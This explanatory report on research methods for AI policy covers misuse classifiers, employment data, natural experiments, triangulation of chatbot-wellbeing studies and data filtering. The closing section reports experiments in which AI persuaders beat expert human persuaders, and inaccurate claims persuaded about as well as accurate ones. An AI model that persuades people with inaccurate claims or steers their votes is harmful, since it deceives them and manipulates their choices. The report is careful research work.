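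Errors by the classifier matter little for a common category and a great deal for a rare one. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a serious attempt at misuse. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 101 conversations in every 10,000, of which about one is genuine. A researcher who took the flags at face value would overestimate misuse a hundredfold. If *q* is the share flagged, *s* the share of real cases caught and *f* the share of innocent ones wrongly flagged, the true share is

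*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

The correction works only if the researcher knows *f* very precisely. If the false alarm rate were 0.9 percent and the researcher believed it was 1 percent, the formula would give a negative number of misusers. Unless people check the flagged conversations, logs are therefore much better evidence about common uses, such as homework and recipes, than about the rare uses that most concern governments.

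Even a perfect classifier could analyze only the conversation, which may not show whether a user who asked for medical advice followed it, ignored it or showed it to a doctor. The log also doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, so it measures how common a use is, not its effect. Someone planning harm may also split a project into innocent-looking questions or spread it over several services.

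### The missing young workers

Employment records come much closer to measuring an outcome people care about, and the debate over them is largely about confounding. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The gap was 19 percent in their August 2026 update, although they found no widespread displacement of workers.

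A fall in the hiring of young programmers would be weak evidence that AI was the cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology companies stopped expanding. The original study therefore compared exposed and unexposed jobs for the same age group within the same firm. If a firm cuts all its hiring by a tenth, the relative gap between the two kinds of job doesn't change. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not see a similar decline, which makes a general slump in those occupations a less likely explanation.

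The remaining alternative explanations are those that affect young people in exposed jobs more than young people in other jobs at the same firm. Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as one such explanation. Most jobs that a language model could do involve working at a computer, which people can often do from home. If beginners learn less when their colleagues are not in the office, firms might hire fewer of them for these jobs, whether or not the firms use AI.

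Researchers can separate the two explanations by examining jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely, and jobs that are easy to do remotely but less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that the pattern also held in occupations unsuited to remote work, which is evidence against remote work being the whole explanation. But exposure and remote work overlap so much that the comparison probably depends on a small part of the labour market, and remote work could still account for some of the gap.

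The treatment is also uncertain, because exposure estimates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with, not whether the employer uses it. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace beginners soon. That would be an effect of AI in one sense, but it would not show that AI can do the work.

Wu (September 2026) looked at graduate unemployment instead and found no spike. This result and the Stanford result can both be true, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who doesn't get a programming job and instead works in a shop or returns to university lowers employment in exposed occupations but isn't counted as unemployed.

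Wu's finding and the payroll data are also compatible in size. Suppose a fifth of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs and a tenth of those jobs disappear. That affects 2 percent of young graduates. If half of those affected find other work or continue studying, unemployment among young graduates rises by one percentage point, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. A relative gap also doesn't show how many jobs have been lost. If exposed employment falls from 100 to 90 while other employment rises from 100 to 111, the gap is 19 percent, and about half of it comes from growth elsewhere. Wu's finding is more relevant to whether governments face mass unemployment, while the payroll data are more relevant to whether beginners are losing a way into particular careers.

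### Natural experiments

The dispute would be easier to settle if some event had given AI to some workers and not others for reasons unrelated to their job prospects. Economists call this a natural experiment. The assignment may be close enough to random even though nobody designed it as research.

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after a decision by the country's data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared changes in the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. This is difference-in-differences, the method He and colleagues used with one company's records. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. The method assumes that, without the block, Italian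 output would have changed in the same way as output elsewhere. Because the fall occurred in one country over two days, another event in Italy at the time could have caused some of it. The recovery also doesn't show that programmers could manage without ChatGPT, since many may have regained access.

Researchers can also estimate effects by comparing people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off. GitHub gave maintainers of the most popular open-source projects free access to its Copilot coding tool, using a threshold to decide who qualified. Maintainers just above the threshold should be very similar to those just below. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, found that access shifted maintainers' activity towards coding and away from managing projects. This design assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that people cannot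 control which side they fall on. The result applies only near the cut-off, so beginners may respond differently.

The second assumption would be a serious problem for any evaluation of the EU's AI Act that compared models trained with just over and just under 10²⁵ operations. Developers know the threshold and choose their own training compute, so a model just below it may be there because its developer wanted to avoid the rules. Also, very few models are close to the threshold.

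Employers often introduce a tool to one team after another, and researchers can then compare workers who already have it with those still waiting. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied such a staggered roll-out among more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and novices gained most. The comparison is valid if the order of the roll-out was unrelated to how each worker's performance would have changed without the tool. Giving the tool first to teams that were already improving would make it look more effective than it was.

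In a staggered roll-out, an analysis may use workers who received the tool early as a control group for those who received it later. If the early recipients are still improving because of the tool, the analysis subtracts their improvement from the effect, so the estimate is too low. Newer methods avoid this problem by using only workers who have not yet received the tool as controls, but fewer of them remain as the roll-out nears its end.

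### Checking the methods against an experiment

Usually nobody can tell whether an observational estimate is right, because there is no experiment to compare it with. Microsoft's release of a Windows feature was an exception. In December 2022, the company switched the feature on for a random 2.6 percent of the devices in one group. In a second, very similar group, 4.5 percent of devices had the feature because their users had chosen it. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) used the first group to find the true effect and then tried to recover it from the second.

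The main obstacle was that people who chose the feature also used their computers more. One remedy is to weight the data. Suppose 80 of 100 experienced users adopt a feature, and 20 of 100 novices do. The feature has no effect on crashes, but 10 percent of experienced users have a crash and 30 percent of novices do. The 100 adopters then have 8 + 6 = 14 crashes and the 100 non-adopters have 2 + 24 = 26, so the feature seems to prevent crashes.

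Now let each person count in inverse proportion to the probability of the choice he or she made. An experienced adopter counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and a novice adopter as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted crash rate among adopters is then

(8 × 1.25 + 6 × 5)/200 = 20 percent

The same calculation for the others also gives 20 percent, so the false effect disappears. This method depends on knowing which users are experienced. It also fails if some kind of user always or never adopts the feature, because then there is nobody to compare them with.

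Young and Dillon tried this method and four others on two outcomes. One was a general measure of the device's performance, which the feature changed only slightly. All five methods gave 95 percent intervals that included the experimental result, but only after the researchers discarded the 32 percent of devices for which there was too little overlap between adopters and others. When flexible machine-learning models fitted the data badly, the final estimate was no better than a simple comparison of averages.

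Every method failed to match the experiment on the other outcome, which the feature was designed to change. The closest estimate was a 54 percent reduction, while the experiment showed 43 percent. Adjusting for all the recorded characteristics hardly improved on the simple comparison. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded characteristic influenced both who chose the feature and this outcome. Microsoft's routine records predicted general performance well, but they predicted this outcome among adopters hardly better than guessing.

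A standard check would not have revealed the error. It sets a limit on how far a hidden confounder could move an estimate:

|bias| ≤ |ρ| *C*_Y *C*_D *S*

*C*_Y and *C*_D measure how strongly the confounder affects the outcome and the treatment, ρ is the correlation between those two influences, and *S* is a scaling factor. Researchers usually ask how strong the confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. It would have had to explain about 75 percent of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to do this to the biased estimate, but only 1.3 percent to do it to the correct one. The check favored the biased estimate because that estimate was large and the correct one was tiny. The check is useful for judging whether an effect exists, but a regulator who needs to know the effect's size should also ask how well the available records predict the outcome.

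The simple comparison did get the direction right for both outcomes. The adjusted estimates also correctly ranked groups of devices by how strongly the feature affected them, but exaggerated the effect in every group. Observational estimates have been less reliable with other data. Young and Dillon reanalysed a well-known trial in which job training raised earnings by about $1,800. With an outside comparison group from one survey, four methods gave estimates between roughly $1,100 and $2,400. With a group from another survey, three methods gave about $1,000 and the fourth gave a loss of about $1,300.

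### When a large sample beats a small trial

Despite these risks, Finke's *In Praise of Observational Evidence* argues that researchers often undervalue observation. Finke works in public health and wants to know whether having a trained health worker at a birth makes the child more likely to be vaccinated. No ethical trial could deny mothers a health worker, but surveys already record both facts for many mothers, along with education, wealth and other likely confounders.

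He recommends that researchers write down the trial they would have run, including who enters it and when, before they look at the results. This can expose errors other than confounding. Some studies seemed to show that statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cancer. They had classified people by how long they took the drug, and people had to stay free of cancer long enough to become long-term users. An analysis of more than 730,000 people, with follow-up starting at the right moment, found no protection. A study of AI tools could make the same mistake if it compared long-term users with people who quit, since people would be more likely to quit if the tool worked badly for them.

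Finke also suggests negative controls, which are outcomes or treatments for which the true effect should be zero. For example, if a cancer drug appears to prevent traffic accidents, the method is at fault. Demirer and colleagues did something similar by applying their analysis of AI coding tools to tools without AI. In the employment data, researchers could look for the same gap in the years before ChatGPT.

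The statistical argument for large samples is that an estimate can be wrong because of bias or because of chance, and only chance shrinks as the sample grows. The typical error is

√(bias² + standard error²)

For an outcome that occurs about half the time, a perfect trial with 100 people in each group has no bias but a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An observational study of a million people has almost no standard error, so if confounding biases its estimate by 3 points, that estimate will usually be closer to the truth than the trial's. With 2,500 people in each group, the trial's standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the trial is the better choice.

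Researchers can calculate an estimate's standard error but not its bias. In the Microsoft data, the estimate for the targeted outcome was off by 11 points despite the very large sample. A randomized trial with only about 40 people in each group would typically be no further off. Finke accepts that nobody can test directly whether a study has measured every confounder. His argument is strongest where a trial of useful size is impossible, as with the effect of AI on a country's employment, because an imperfect comparison is usually the only one available.

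## How can experiments and real-world records be combined?

Experiments and records tend to go wrong in different ways, so studying one question with both can expose errors that either alone would miss. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried this to learn how chatbots affect people's emotional lives. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) pairs an analysis of ChatGPT's usage logs with a four-week randomized trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full.

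For the log analysis, the researchers used language models to search more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotional involvement such as seeking support or expressing affection. For the trial, they recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

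### What the trial corrected

In a separate sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the affective cues appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues, and the chatbot's own messages contained more of them in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, which would produce the difference in ordinary conversations even if voice had no effect.

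This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't fully test it. Nearly 70 percent of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, many had to discuss topics they hadn't chosen, and those assigned to voice could still type. Voice may have a larger effect on the few people who seek it out than on recruits who would not have chosen it.

### What the researchers did not assign

Random assignment protects against confounding only in comparisons between the groups that the researchers assigned. Even in the trial, much of what the researchers measured depended on the participants' own choices.

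| | In the trial | In the usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Researchers assigned it | Users chose it |
| Kind of conversation | Researchers assigned personal, practical or free choice | Users chose it |
| Minutes a day | Participants chose, with a target of at least five | Users chose |
| Use of any chatbot | Everyone used one | Everyone used one |
| Loneliness at the start | Questionnaire | No record |

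Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This finding is observational because, as in the biology trial, people chose how much to use the AI. Their daily averages ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that would not account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

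Heavy use was also associated with signs of dependence on the live platform. Trouble in a person's life could produce the same pattern in both studies, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the chatbot caused the dependence. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the logs to separate the chatbot's influence from that of such events.

Time spent also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, and the assignment itself caused this difference. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time in their main analysis and found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time.

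Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a false effect. Suppose the chatbot has no influence on loneliness, but half the participants have a bad month and end it with a loneliness score of 3 instead of 2. With text, people having a bad month chat for 6 minutes a day and the others for 3. Voice adds 3 minutes for everyone, raising these times to 9 and 6 minutes. Among people who chat for 6 minutes, all the text users have had a bad month and none of the voice users have, so voice seems to lower loneliness by one point.

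Comparing the groups as originally assigned, without adjusting for time, avoids this error. Phang and colleagues plot those groups' averages, but the tests behind their main findings adjust for time. Those tests also adjust for dependence measured after a week of use, which could hide any effect from that week.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain why participants on average became less lonely and socialised less. Fewer than two in five recruits finished. If people's reasons for leaving differed between groups, the remaining participants were no longer comparable across groups.

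### Looking for studies with different biases

Epidemiologists use the term "triangulation" for the deliberate use of dissimilar studies to answer a causal question. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set minimum conditions for it. Researchers must compare at least two approaches that address the same question but have unrelated main sources of bias. They must name those biases, allow for differences in the length and timing of exposure, and, where possible, state the direction in which each bias would push the result.

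The direction of bias matters because if one study probably overestimates an effect and another probably underestimates it, the truth is likely to lie between them, as Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) explain in *Evidence triangulation in health research*. The studies of programmers can't be combined this way, even though their biases may be opposite, because they measured different things. METR's second trial measured the time per task and probably understated the benefit of AI, because developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The GitHub study counted commits and releases, and its records may overstate the benefit if people adopt tools just as they become busy.

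Applying several statistical methods to one dataset isn't triangulation either. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the same unmeasured confounder would bias all of them, so their results might agree only because they share that bias. The five methods in the Microsoft study, for example, all failed to match the experimental result on the same outcome.

Disagreement between approaches can also be informative. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease: studies that followed people over time, drug trials, and genetic studies. The genetic studies use inherited variants that slightly raise or lower blood pressure. Chance distributes these variants among people, somewhat as a trial randomly assigns treatments. All three kinds of evidence showed that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease, but the genetic studies found the largest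 effect and the drug trials the smallest.

The expected biases could not explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the follow-up studies. The likely explanation is the difference in duration. The variants had acted throughout people's lives, for about 55 years on average, while the follow-up studies covered 13 years and the trials fewer than 5. After allowing for duration, the results broadly agreed. A four-week chatbot trial and a survey of people who have used chatbots for years could differ for the same reason, even if both are right.

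A weak study can add more than another strong one if it has a different weakness. In an earlier invented example, two small-model experiments on filtering gave a likelihood ratio of 6.5. More such experiments could never raise it above 7, because they all depend on the assumption that model size does not reverse the effect. A hypothetical comparison of released models would favour filtering 70 percent of the time if filtering works at full scale and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable result has a ratio of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But if the comparison's errors are unrelated to model size, that result raises the combined ratio to about 15. A regulator who initially gave filtering a 50 percent chance of working at full scale would then give it a 94 percent chance.

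Researchers with many approaches to choose from may be tempted to report only those that agree. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest registering the plan before the analysis, although they note that researchers have not yet established how well this works for triangulation. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* likewise recommends choosing the approaches together in advance, so that they differ in method, population or measurement. If a review instead gathers existing studies, they may all have the same flaw.

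### When varied sources share an error

Gutierrez and colleagues warn that studies can look very different and still share a bias. In the chatbot studies, the same automatic classifiers identified affective cues in both the logs and the trial. If the classifiers handle transcribed speech worse than typed text, the comparison between voice and text could be wrong in both studies. The questionnaires do not depend on the classifiers, so they provide a more independent check.

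A more general objection is to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the idea that more varied evidence gives a conclusion more support. Claveau and Grenier (2019) used probability models to show that the thesis fails in many circumstances, and concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb.

A simple case shows how it can fail. Imagine a new kind of test that has only a 20 percent chance of being sound, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is worthless and comes up positive at random 10 percent of the time. A single positive result has a likelihood ratio of

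(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1) = 3.5

Positive results from two unrelated tests of this kind give 3.5², or about 12. Two positive results from repeating one test give

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²)/(0.8 × 0.1²) = 26

Repeating the test works better here because a worthless test would rarely give two positive results, so a second positive result is evidence that the test is sound.

This depends on the worthless test making random errors. If it made the same error every time, repeating it would leave the ratio at 3.5, while two unrelated tests would still give 12. Confounding and differences between small and large models are persistent errors of this kind, so varied evidence remains the better choice for them, provided the sources are independent. When a method is new and erratic, it makes sense to repeat it before adding others.

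### Carrying an effect to another population

Records can also help researchers to calculate what an experiment would have found somewhere else. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population where only observational studies are possible. In the simplest case, researchers measure the effect separately in each subgroup of the experiment, then average these effects using the subgroup shares in the target population:

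τ* = Σ τ(*z*) *P**(*z*)

Here τ(*z*) is the effect in subgroup *z*, *P**(*z*) is that subgroup's share of the target population, and τ* is the expected effect in that population. The experiment supplies τ(*z*) and the records supply *P**(*z*).

Suppose, for example, that access to an AI system raises novices' scores on a laboratory task by 1 point and experts' scores by 8. In a trial where 90 percent of participants are novices, the average effect is

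0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 points

If only 40 percent of the people who use the system are novices, the expected effect is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 points

A regulator who relied on the trial's average would underestimate the effect threefold, even if the researchers had done everything right.

The calculation assumes that the effect on a novice, or on an expert, is the same in both populations. The subgroups must capture every difference between the populations that changes the effect. If experts in the trial were friendly academics with time to experiment, and experts elsewhere are rushed, grouping by expertise alone is not enough. Subgroup labels must also mean the same thing in both populations. "Senior" may mean ten years' experience at one company and three at another, so matching the share of senior staff would not match their experience. The treatment has to be the same too.

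Every subgroup in the target must also appear in the experiment. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Netflix, gives the example of a coding agent. A two-week experiment might cover ordinary debugging, but after release people start using the agent to move old programs to new systems. Reweighting can correct for a change in how common debugging is, but it cannot recover the effect on a task that nobody tried in the experiment, however much data the experiment produced.

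A transported estimate is less precise when it depends on a small subgroup. If the trial in the example had 200 participants, with each subgroup split equally between AI and no AI, only 20 would be experts. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would be about 0.7 for the trial average of 1.7, but about 1.4 for the transported estimate of 5.2, which depends mostly on those 20 experts. The 95 percent interval for the transported estimate would run from about 2.5 to 7.9 points. A researcher who expects to transport a result should therefore recruit more people from the subgroups that are common in the target population, even if they are hard to find.

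Pearl and Bareinboim argue that most writing on external validity lists threats but rarely states the assumptions under which a result would carry over to another population. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because naming threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking where the study and target populations may differ. A set of rules then determines, before anyone collects data, whether the effect can be transported to the target population and which measurements that would require. This method is useful, but a wrong diagram can produce a wrong answer.

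Few researchers have used such methods to answer practical questions. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that transported an effect, of which 44 mainly developed new methods. Of the 20 that set out to answer a practical question, nine also had complete data on treatments and outcomes in the target population, which lets researchers compare the transported estimate with what happened. A regulator could ask for this test where such data exist before relying on a transported estimate where they don't.

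Records can also help predict an experiment's long-term effects. Chou and colleagues describe the surrogate index, in which researchers use records to learn how an early measure predicts a later outcome, then apply that relationship to an experiment's early results. Suppose a new voice raises dependence by 0.1 points after a month, and in the records each extra point of dependence is associated with 0.5 points more loneliness two years later. The predicted effect is a 0.05-point increase in loneliness after two years. This prediction would be wrong if the voice also affected loneliness in some other way, or if dependence and later loneliness had a common cause.

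### How cancer researchers grade mixed evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, judges whether substances cause cancer when nobody can ethically test them on people. Its expert groups separately grade studies of cancer in humans, experiments on animals, and evidence about mechanisms, such as whether a substance damages DNA. They then combine the grades using published rules.

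The agency places a substance in Group 1, carcinogenic to humans, when the evidence in humans is sufficient. It can also do so when the human evidence falls short, if the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence from exposed people that the substance acts through a mechanism typical of carcinogens. Limited human evidence with sufficient animal evidence usually leads to Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", and sufficient animal evidence alone to Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Knowledge of the mechanism can also lower a substance's classification. Limonene, a substance in citrus oil, causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people don't have, so the agency placed it in Group 3, not classifiable.

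The International Agency for Research on Cancer groups substances and habits by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how many cases they cause. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, the group with the strongest evidence, although smoking causes far more cases.

In 1965, Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, the order of events, a relationship between dose and effect, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. He did not treat them as a checklist or claim that any of them could settle the question.

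The chatbot studies show why it would be a mistake to count how many of Hill's viewpoints the evidence satisfies. The link between heavy use and dependence is plausible, increases with time spent and appears in both the trial and the platform data. A personal crisis that causes both could still explain all of this. Lawlor and colleagues say triangulation resembles Hill's consistency, which means that different people have observed a result in different places, circumstances and times. Triangulation requires more than repetition, because researchers who repeat a confounded study in ten countries may find the same false effect each time.

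A regulator could adapt the agency's scheme to AI by treating small-model experiments like animal studies, since both use a stand-in that may respond differently from the target. Small models are in some respects better stand-ins than animals because developers build them in much the same way as large models. Developers can also train a series of models of increasing size to see whether an effect grows or shrinks, while animal researchers have no comparable series leading up to humans.

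In other respects, animals are better stand-ins for people than small models are for large ones. Rats have livers, so they can get liver cancer, while a small model may lack the ability that makes a large one dangerous. Human biology changes so slowly that a cancer finding remains relevant for decades, whereas developers replace their leading models within months. Toxicologists also have a longer record to draw on. Most substances known to cause cancer in people have caused it in at least one animal species in adequate tests, though this reveals little about how often a substance causes cancer in animals but not in people. The record for small models comes mostly from studies such as *DataDecide*, which predicted general test scores rather than dangers. For now, a small-model result on its own seems closest to Group 2B.

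### A procedure, applied to data filtering

These methods suggest an order of work for a regulator with mixed evidence:

1. State the effect sought, including the treatment, control condition, outcome and target system.
2. Rate each study on the four kinds of validity.
3. List the assumptions that the studies share.
4. Derive from the experiments a prediction that real-world records could contradict.
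5. Write down what a disagreement would mean.
6. Check the prediction.

For data filtering, the treatment could be removing documents on hazardous biology before pretraining, and the control could be the same recipe without that step. The target would be a frontier model, and the outcome could be its score on questions about hazardous biology, without internet access or documents in the prompt. This outcome is narrower than "danger", but researchers can study it with both experiments and records.

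The available evidence might then receive these ratings:

| Evidence | Statistical | Internal | External | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Rathi and Radford, up to 1.8 billion parameters | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| A comparison of released frontier models | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fair |

The study by O'Brien and colleagues rates only fair on statistical validity because they released one model for each dataset. Rathi and Radford's study rates weak on construct validity because they filtered medicine instead of a dangerous subject. Small samples and confounding weaken any comparison of released models. The ratings also depend on the decision the evidence will inform. Chou and colleagues argue that researchers should validate evidence for its intended use, and a study can be good enough for choosing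 which filter to investigate further but not for estimating that filter's effect.

Both experiments assume that large models cannot infer the missing facts from what remains in their training data, and that a company's filter would catch about as much as the researchers' filters did. Agreement between the experiments does not support either assumption.

If the experiments are a good guide, a developer's models should become worse at hazardous biology after it starts filtering, relative to their performance in neighbouring subjects. Other developers' models should show no such change. With invented figures, suppose that one developer's score on hazardous biology goes from 60 to 50 after it introduces a filter, while its score on ordinary biology rises from 70 to 80. At a developer that never filters, the scores rise from 60 to 70 and from 70 to 80. The estimated effect is then

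[(50 − 60) − (80 − 70)] − [(70 − 60) − (80 − 70)] = −20 points

Performance on ordinary biology controls for general progress. The testers would need versions of the models without safety training, because a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. Based on the experiments, the gap should also largely close when testers put the relevant papers in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given abstracts. If a developer's models had instead become worse at reasoning about hazardous biology, the papers would help much less.

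If the records showed no gap, the regulator should not immediately conclude that filtering fails in large models, because the filter might have missed most of the material. A developer could test this by planting harmless invented facts in some of the documents that the filter should remove, then asking the finished model about them. If the model did not know these facts but still did well on hazardous biology, it probably inferred the answers or learned them from other sources, and the small models would have been a poor guide. The dispute over algorithmic progress similarly prompted experiments, which found an advantage that grows with computing power.

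Outsiders cannot yet carry out this check because it requires knowing when each developer began filtering and what it removed. König and colleagues note that even developers of open-weight models commonly omit details of their pretraining data. The closest real-world case is the DNA model Evo 2. Some of its capabilities improved after further training on the virus genomes its developers had excluded. This fits the prediction that filtering removes knowledge, but there is no unfiltered version for comparison. The case for filtering frontier models therefore still depends on the small-model experiments' shared assumption about model size. A regulator with confidential access to developers' filtering records and to models without safety training could test that assumption.

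## What does a capability finding justify in policy?

A capability finding shows what a model can do under test conditions. Even if an experiment leaves no doubt that a model can do something dangerous, a regulator still won't know whether the model will hurt anyone, whether a rule would prevent that harm, or whether the rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Several other things have to happen before the ability causes harm, and evidence about them usually comes from other sources.

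### From a test result to harm

For a model's capability to cause harm, someone must have access to the model and want to misuse it. That person must also obtain everything else the plan requires, because lacking any of it can stop the plan even if the model has made other steps easier. In the biology trial, for example, the researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. Defences such as account checks, police work or a sceptical public must then fail. A successful misuse may harm one person or millions.

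Suppose a million people have access to a model, 1 in 10,000 of them wants to cause a particular harm, 1 in 10 of those can get everything else they need, and the defences fail 1 time in 5. The expected number of successes is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 2

In this invented example, a law that halves the failure rate of the defences prevents as much harm as one that halves access to the model. In practice, the factors affect one another. A better model may remove other bottlenecks, or more people may try because the model is better, so a regulator can't assume that last year's figures still hold.

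### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is a useful case because researchers have measured the capability unusually well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation with an AI on a non-political topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

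The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The first column of figures shows how far each group moved attitudes relative to the control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
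|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes only from the second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They also saw what it would have written at key moments in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

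The same experiment tested whether the AI's advantage depended on the length and speed of its replies. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims correlated strongly with the amount of persuasion, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently of length and speed, so the evidence that making more claims increases persuasion is weaker than the evidence that the combined limit reduces it.

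In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, although the stakes were low.

Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the first three experiments, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

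### The links outside the experiment

The experiments settle the capability question for text conversations between strangers. The persuaders were commercial models given written instructions, so access to this capability does not require special training. The motive to use it is also clear. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like political candidates and hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once. People in the texting industry disagree about whether this will help campaigns.

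A likely bottleneck is attention. Participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters ignore a text from a campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives the example of a firm whose 3 million texts led to 35,000 conversations. Suppose that each text went to a different person, and that every conversation was as persuasive as those in the experiments, which is generous. The average shift across everyone contacted would then be

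12.9 × 35,000/3,000,000 ≈ 0.15 points

After several months the shift would be about 0.02 points. Such a small shift could still matter in a very close race, but rival campaigns can buy the same tools, and their efforts may partly cancel out. The effects might last longer or build up if people talked to a persuasive chatbot every week, but nobody has tested this yet.

A regulator also can't convert a 13-point shift on an attitude scale into a number of votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money. But across their two experiments, with 14,779 people, they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

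Estimates of how many people are exposed differ widely. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a Pew survey found that 8 percent of adults had used chatbots for election information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026). AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. The second figure may include people who saw AI summaries in search results but didn't open a chatbot.

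Voters can also be exposed to influence that no campaign arranged. In a Yale University study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, 36 percent asked for help choosing a candidate. After users described their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were biased or changed anyone's vote.

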